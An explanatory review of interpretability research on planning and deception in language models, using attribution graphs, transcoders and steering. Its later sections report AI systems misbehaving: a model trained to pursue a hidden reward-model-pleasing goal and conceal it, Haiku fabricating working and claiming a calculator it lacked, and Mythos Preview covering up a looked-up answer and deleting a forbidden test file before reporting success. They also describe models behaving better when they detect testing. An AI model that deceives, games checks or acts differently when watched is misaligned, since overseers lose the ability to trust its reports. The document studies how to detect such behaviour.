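Smaller models seem not to plan rhymes at the newline. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the Haiku result with public CLTs for four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. With one of the CLTs for Gemma 2 2B, injecting a rhyme word at the newline made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples. The line ended in the injected rhyme in 38 samples, compared with 21 without steering, and most of that small rise disappeared when Jacopin excluded lines that ended in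 the injected word itself.

That experiment might have missed a plan stored in some other form, because its features promote a word as output. Jacopin therefore ran a test without a transcoder, using pairs of poems that were identical up to the newline except for the last word before it. When all of one poem's activity at the newline was replaced with the other's, at every layer, the model produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This is good evidence that Gemma 2 2B does not carry the rhyme at the newline. The plan could still be stored at the last word, where the replacement left the activity unchanged. Jacopin considers the result a limit on how far the Haiku finding extends, not a refutation.

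### Planning in code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, also found no planning when Gemma 2 2B completed the carrot couplet with "a crunchy habit". Features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last step. The researchers then examined 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned model solves.

In this study, a feature counts as planning if it promotes a future token and suppressing it has three effects: the next token changes, at least one token in between changes, and the future token no longer appears. By this test, the model planned in 13 tasks and improvised in 11. The other 36 tasks received neither label. In one planning case, the model was writing a program that sorts pairs by their second element, which requires the index "1". A feature for "1" was active eight tokens earlier, when the model was about to write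 a comma. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead.

The test requires that the intermediate tokens change, but doesn't require that they suit the planned token, so a feature can pass just because removing it disrupts the program. This seems to have happened in a task on tetrahedral numbers (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid). The earliest feature that the researchers count as planning the "2" in the formula is in layer 0, at the word "find" in the instructions. That word appears to come before the prompt mentions tetrahedral numbers. Activity at a token cannot depend on later text, so this feature could not yet represent a plan for the formula.

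Nainani and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned model with its base version. The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for both the correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign, and suppressing the minus sign features produced the correct formula. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans that the base model can already form.

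Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining may do little to encourage planning because the model predicts each word of an existing text, so it is given the correct "an" even if it would have written "a". In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, which may make planning more useful. They did not test this idea. The open models in these studies have at most 32 billion parameters.

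### Computation within one pass and over many tokens

A model can do a long computation across many layers while choosing one token, or spread it over many tokens that it writes. The number of layers limits the length of the first kind but not the second.

Within a forward pass, a feature can affect only later layers, so a chain of MLP features in a 26-layer model has at most 26 features, even if it spans a thousand prompt tokens.

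The limit also applies to a plan that the model holds internally while it writes. Suppose a 40-layer model stores a planned rhyme in layer 27 at the newline token. Later tokens can read it only in layer 28 or above. If one of them revises the plan in layer 35, the next token can read the revision only in layer 36 or above. After a few such revisions no layers remain, so the model can't keep building on hidden results indefinitely, though any number of later tokens can read a stored plan.

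Writing an intermediate result as text removes this limit, because each new token enters at the first layer. Over 100 generated tokens, a 26-layer model can run up to 2,600 layers in sequence. Models seem to use little or no extra depth within a pass on harder problems, so long solutions probably rely heavily on the generated text.

In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, a result seems to appear in the text before the model represents it internally. A user asks Haiku to join the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make one. The model writes "BOMB", but in the graph separate features promote the individual letters, and nothing combines them into the idea of a bomb before the word is written. Later passes can read the finished word, but the model still does not refuse until it has written that it will explain how to make a bomb and has begun to do so. When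 the researchers activated a "make a bomb" feature at the word "BOMB", the model could refuse immediately.

A target can also shape the written steps that lead to it. In another example, Haiku has to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and the user suggests that the answer is 4. Haiku can't calculate the cosine directly, and it writes 0.8. The graph traces the 0.8 to the suggested 4 and the coming multiplication by 5, so the model has worked backwards by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps led to the new one. The graph doesn't explain why the model relies on the suggestion, because the graph holds attention fixed.

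### Attribution across generated text

Researchers can also trace a computation through the text a model writes, using a graph whose nodes are pieces of text instead of features. Many earlier methods measure only the prompt's direct effect on each generated piece and ignore the text generated in between. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces CAGE, a method that also counts influence passing through that intermediate text. CAGE can use any existing attribution method to score how much each earlier piece of text affects each generated one. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the scores of the inputs to each generated piece sum to 1. It then adds up the influence over all routes through the graph, as is done with feature graphs, except that the steps run through the text rather than the layers.

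Suppose a prompt has two sentences, P and Q, and the model writes an intermediate result R and then an answer. R gets 0.9 of its input from P and 0.1 from Q. The answer gets 0.8 from R and 0.2 from Q. A method that counts only direct influence gives P no credit for the answer. Adding the routes through R gives

P: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Q: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct attribution on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks required models to combine several pieces of information or write out their reasoning. CAGE improved attribution quality scores by 40% on average and up to 134%.

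The paper describes the method as an abstraction, not a direct account of the model's internal computation. Removing negative scores hides cases in which one sentence rules out an answer that another supports. Multiplying shares can also give credit to the wrong text. Suppose the model writes "The red train leaves at nine", taking the colour from sentence P and the time from sentence Q. If the answer uses only the time, P still receives credit because the graph treats the whole sentence as one node.

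CAGE also can't show what the model represented when it wrote each piece. In the rhyme example, a text graph might link the newline to both "like" and "rabbit", but it would not show that the newline held candidate rhymes. A feature graph shows the candidates, but it covers one output token at a time, and the earlier words are fixed inputs. The graph for "rabbit" does not show that the "rabbit" features also helped produce "like", so Lindsey and colleagues needed a second graph for that word.

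Much of the model's activity never reaches the first layer of the next pass. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000), whereas the residual stream that produced it has thousands of dimensions. The written word "rabbit" doesn't show that the model rejected "habit" or how confident it was in "rabbit". Later passes can still read traces of this information through attention to earlier tokens, but only in layers above the ones that produced it. A complete trace therefore has to follow both the written words and this stored activity.

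Researchers could build a feature graph for every token and connect the graphs through the words the model wrote. However, a feature only shifts the probabilities of words, and the model then picks one. If a feature raises the probability of "like" from 0.4 to 0.6, it changes whether the model writes "like" in about a fifth of samples. In the rest, it has no effect on later text through that word. Estimating the effect therefore takes many reruns. A hidden goal might also have no single answer token from which to start the trace.

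Interventions can separate the influence of the text from the influence of stored activity. Lindsey and colleagues changed the newline features while keeping the words of the second line fixed, so any effect on "rabbit" had to come through stored activity. When they let the model rewrite the line, the effect could also come through the new words. A further test would keep the rewritten words, restore the newline's original activity and recompute the later tokens. Any change in the final word would then come through the text.

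## Can deception be traced in the same way?

Researchers can check a planned rhyme against the text, where it eventually appears, but a deceptive answer leaves out the information that would expose it. Suppose a car dealer's chatbot tells a customer that a car has never had an accident, although the chatbot's instructions mention one. The model may simply have overlooked the accident. To trace the answer as deception, researchers would have to show that the model represents the accident when it answers, that it also represents a reason to deny the accident (such as making the sale), and that this reason causes the denial.

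Finding active features for the accident in the original run would support the first claim. To test the other two, researchers could remove the features for making the sale and rerun the model on two prompts that differ only in the car's history. If the model is deceiving the customer, its answers to "Has this car had an accident?" should be:

| Car's history | With the sale features | Without them |
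|---|---|---|
| Accident | "No" | "Yes" |
| No accident | "No" | "No" |

The second row is a control. If removing the features also produced "yes" for a car with no accident, the features would merely make the word "yes" less likely. A full trace would also identify the steps between the reason and the answer, and show that blocking those steps removes the effect.

### Why detection is easier than tracing

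To detect deception, researchers only need some activity that differs between deceptive and honest text, but that difference may come from the subject of the text. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a technical report released with the model in November 2025, describes an SAE feature that is active on accounts of scams. The feature was also active when a user wanted help with a harmless roleplay for call-centre training. Anthropic could not rule out that the model represented the roleplay as deceptive.

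Sparse features don't seem to improve detection either. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares SAE features with the full activity about two-thirds of the way through Gemma-2-27B, and the SAE features detect deception no better overall. Their main advantage is that researchers can try to link them into a circuit.

The best place to detect deception can also differ from the best place to change it. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B a fact and a question about it, sometimes with an instruction to deceive and sometimes with only an incentive. When the model had only an incentive, a probe at layer 35 of 80 separated deceptive from honest answers with 93% accuracy on the answer's tokens, but with 53% accuracy on the last token of the prompt, barely better than guessing.

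Yet steering worked best with directions taken from that last prompt token. Adding such a direction at layers 19 to 32 raised a judge model's score for leaving out the truth from 49.7 to 87.8 out of 100, and subtracting it lowered the score to 14.0. Averaging over many prompts may reveal a difference that is too small to detect on any single prompt, and steering then amplifies it at 14 layers and every token. The direction can therefore cause deception even if the model doesn't normally decide to deceive at that token. Strong steering also has effects that aren't specific to the chosen direction. Subtracting a direction for fabrication turned 86% to 97% of fabricated answers honest, but random directions did the same for 35%.

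### A model with a hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's answers. The researchers who built the model with the hidden goal first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which claimed that reward models favour certain quirks, such as chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit some of these quirks and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit quirks that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

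Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features on ordinary text and the invented documents, but not on conversations. One feature represented the quirks described in the fictional study. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic, but in only one of 100 controls with the same text outside a conversation. Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations and at most 3% of the controls.

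In the attribution graphs, features for the conversation format activate these quirk features, which combine with features for the topic to promote a particular quirk. Suppressing the quirk features changed the output in each example:

| Quirk | Trained directly? | Normal output | With quirk features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the task after a poem | No | about 48% | about 12% |
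| Advising the user to call 9-1-1 after a question about law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Advising the user to vote after the same question | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Naming an ingredient for soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

The quirk features had only a weak influence on the word "chocolate". Features for herbs and other ordinary ingredients promoted it more strongly, without involving the quirk features. Training had apparently turned this quirk into a habit that depends little on the wider aim.

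The interventions show that a concealed aim influences what the model writes, but they don't trace how the model conceals it. The graphs, which each explain a quirk, don't show why the model keeps its aim secret when asked about it.

The investigators also knew the goal beforehand, had the documents that described it, and used those documents to train the CLT, which made a matching feature more likely. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether their method could find subtler goals that no particular document describes. In a blog post about a replication of the model, Anthropic researchers said they were unsure whether finding a matching feature would have helped a team uncover the goal.

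Investigators who don't know the goal could list the features that are active in nearly all conversations but rarely elsewhere, a method Lindsey and colleagues suggest for auditing a model's ingrained traits. Many of those features might only recognise the conversation format, so investigators would still need to intervene on each one to test its effect.

### Reasoning backwards from a suggested answer

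In the cosine example from the previous section, Haiku works backwards from the user's suggested answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared this with a problem Haiku can solve, the square root of 0.64, and it found the correct root even when they changed the suggested answer. In the cosine problem, suppressing the features for either the suggested answer of 4 or division by 5 moved the response away from 0.8, as the graph predicted.

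In another version, which suggested no answer, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, though it did not have one. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, but Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the model might have done one that their method could not detect.

The cosine case shows that the suggestion causes the false working, but not that the model hides a truth it represents. Haiku can't calculate the cosine, so it has no correct value to conceal. It might be concealing how it got 0.8, but the graph does not show that the model represents the difference between its actual method and the one it describes. Lindsey and colleagues also had a clear guess about what they would find, so the result does not show how well the method works without such a guess.

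### Features active during concealment

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, traced concealment across layers in Qwen3-4B. They gave the model a random code, told it the code had to stay hidden, and then asked for it. Using attribution graphs built with per-layer transcoders, they followed the edges from words such as "hidden" towards the output. They kept the features that, when steered, could change whether the model revealed the code. Their list has 112 entries, four of them repeats, and about four-fifths of the features are in layers 0 to 12.

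Of the ten features that appeared in the most prompts, two are in layers 7 and 8 and the rest are in layers 23 to 31. A layer-8 feature for secrets has direct edges to six of the others. Those six must be in layer 23 or above, so each edge spans at least 15 layers. In a per-layer graph, such edges are evidence of long reach. Lim and colleagues report how often each edge appeared but not how strong it was, so the edges may be weak.

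They then steered all ten features together. Subtracting five times each feature's normal strength made the model reveal the code in every prompt where it had hidden it. This is a much larger change than ablation, because it leaves each feature at −4 times its normal strength. Adding five times the normal strength made the model hide the code in only 21% of the prompts where it had revealed it. It also made the model reveal the code in half of the prompts where it had hidden it.

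Steering two features, the layer-8 one and a layer-23 feature for obscuring information, made the model reveal the code every time. Other pairs from the top ten succeeded 45.8% of the time on average, so this pair is unusually effective, although strong steering of other secrecy-related features often works too. The experiment is better described as tracing secret-keeping than deception, because the model was following an instruction to keep the code hidden and could refuse to reveal it without stating anything false.

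Anthropic found a case without such an instruction in an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. In a test, the model's web search returned invented news that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team in a scandal, and the model left this out of the summary of the field it gave the user. In an SAE at the model's middle layer, features for ignoring planted instructions were active, as was one for "holding back one's true thoughts". The model seems to have treated the news as a trick while also representing its own silence as concealment. The active features alone don't show which of these caused the omission.

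The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, describes a clearer cover-up. An early version of the model accidentally saw an answer it was not supposed to look up. It submitted the answer and widened the margin of error so that the result would look less suspicious. Anthropic used an SAE about two-thirds of the way through the model. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search that exposed the answer, but features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active during the cover-up. The reason for the wider margin also appeared in the model's written reasoning.

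Another experiment in the same card shows why an active feature is hard to interpret. In a different session, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Anthropic found that steering the feature in either direction reduced the searching. The model did the task by ordinary means when the feature was suppressed, and refused the task as unsafe when it was strengthened. In other settings, moderate strengthening increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering reduced it. The same feature can therefore lead the model to consider a forbidden action or to avoid it. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model takes some reckless actions while aware that they are transgressive.

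### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than usual. To find out whether it does, researchers can suppress the activity that represents being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse.

According to the news site Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during the model's training and were active when researchers tried to trick it into blackmail. Suppressing these features made the model mention testing much less often and, in some cases, misbehave more.

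The effect was smaller in Opus 4.5. Anthropic suppressed test-awareness directions from the middle layer, at a strength of a quarter of the average activation size, and misbehaviour rose modestly in automated audits. Suppressing random features had a similar but weaker effect, so part of the rise came from steering itself. The model's behaviour didn't change in tests of whether it would sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Blackmail increased slightly when Anthropic suppressed some of the test-awareness directions, but not when it suppressed random ones.

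For Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed test awareness at every layer, with a strength equal to a tenth of the average size of the model's activity in the middle layer. This mainly made the model more willing to help users with harmful requests. Deception increased only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. In the Claude Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic reports that the model's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, but that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

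*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that across 35 open models, the best layer for a test-awareness probe was typically 46% of the way through. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the test-awareness direction at three layers at once made the model worse at telling tests from real use. Its score fell from 0.676 to 0.552, where 0.5 is chance. A random control had no such effect.

The drop of 0.124 was about seven times as large as the drop from steering any single layer. If the three layers contributed equally and independently, the combined drop would be only about three times as large. The paper concludes that changing the behaviour takes a strong intervention spread over several layers. The difference could also arise if the behaviour changes only past a threshold, and each single-layer change was too small to cross it.

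*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a more concentrated effect in Qwen3-8B. Steering at a single layer made the model mention being tested more often only if that layer was within a narrow band, where it raised a judge's score by up to about 1.5. The largest increases were about 0.7 in Olmo3-7B Think and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B Think. The two papers measure different outcomes in different models, so they don't show whether test awareness is generally spread across many layers or confined to a few.

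### When the dictionary misses the reason

In another Mythos Preview session, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Anthropic examined the session with an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe an activity vector in words. At about 10% of the tokens, the descriptions referred to someone grading the work, though the model never mentioned grading in its text. The SAE had no matching feature, possibly because it was too small to learn one. Verbalizers can invent details, and Anthropic did not test whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour.

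Missing features can also stop a trace. In the malware request, error nodes represented nearly all of the garbled words, probably because the transcoder was trained on little text like them. That example involved no deception, but if a model lied because of equally unusual text, such as a coded message, researchers could find the features that promote the lie but not what activated them.

A search that finds no deception is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model's answer is deceptive, and a graph would reveal this a quarter of the time, roughly the share of prompts on which Lindsey and colleagues gain satisfying insight. If the method never raises a false alarm, the chance of deception after a search that finds nothing is

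(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

Lindsey and colleagues likewise caution that a failure to find problems with their current methods should only slightly reduce concern about a model.

### Would a deceptive plan have a long reach?

One could argue that a deceptive plan has to leave lasting features, because the model must keep its aim available, compare it with the truth and adjust many words to fit. Later layers can do this only if they can read the aim, so researchers would have many places to find it. The quirk features that were active in every conversation support this argument, as do the edges from layer 8 to layers 23 and above in Qwen3-4B.

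However, an aim can persist through a long text without reaching far through the layers. In the hidden-goal model, the conversation format activates the quirk features, so the model can work out its aim again at each token. If an aim appears at layer 10 and has its whole effect by layer 13, its reach is only three layers, even if it influences every sentence. A model may also deceive out of habit, much as the hidden-goal model recommends chocolate, in which case there may be no plan to find.

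The opposing view is that a plan may be spread over redundant features, attention and many tokens. Suppose a false answer leads the true one by 1.5 logits, and 20 features each contribute 0.1 to that lead. Removing any one feature leaves a lead of 1.4, so each looks unimportant, but removing all 20 would restore the true answer. The larger effect of steering three layers in Llama fits this view, though it doesn't establish it.

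Freezing attention can even reverse the conclusion about what a feature does. In the "BOMB" example, Haiku's late refusal comes in a new sentence that begins with "However". Lindsey and colleagues set the features for starting a new sentence to zero. With attention frozen, the model mostly refused directly, but when attention could change in response, the model kept complying. A frozen-attention graph of a deceptive answer could be wrong in the same way about whether a feature causes or prevents the deception.

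So far, researchers have found features for concealment and test awareness in several models, usually by searching one layer for concepts they had chosen in advance. None of these studies traces how a model's representations of the truth and of a reason to hide it lead through the layers to a false statement. Anthropic's SAEs for Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview each cover a single layer, so they can show that a feature is active there but not how it influences the output.
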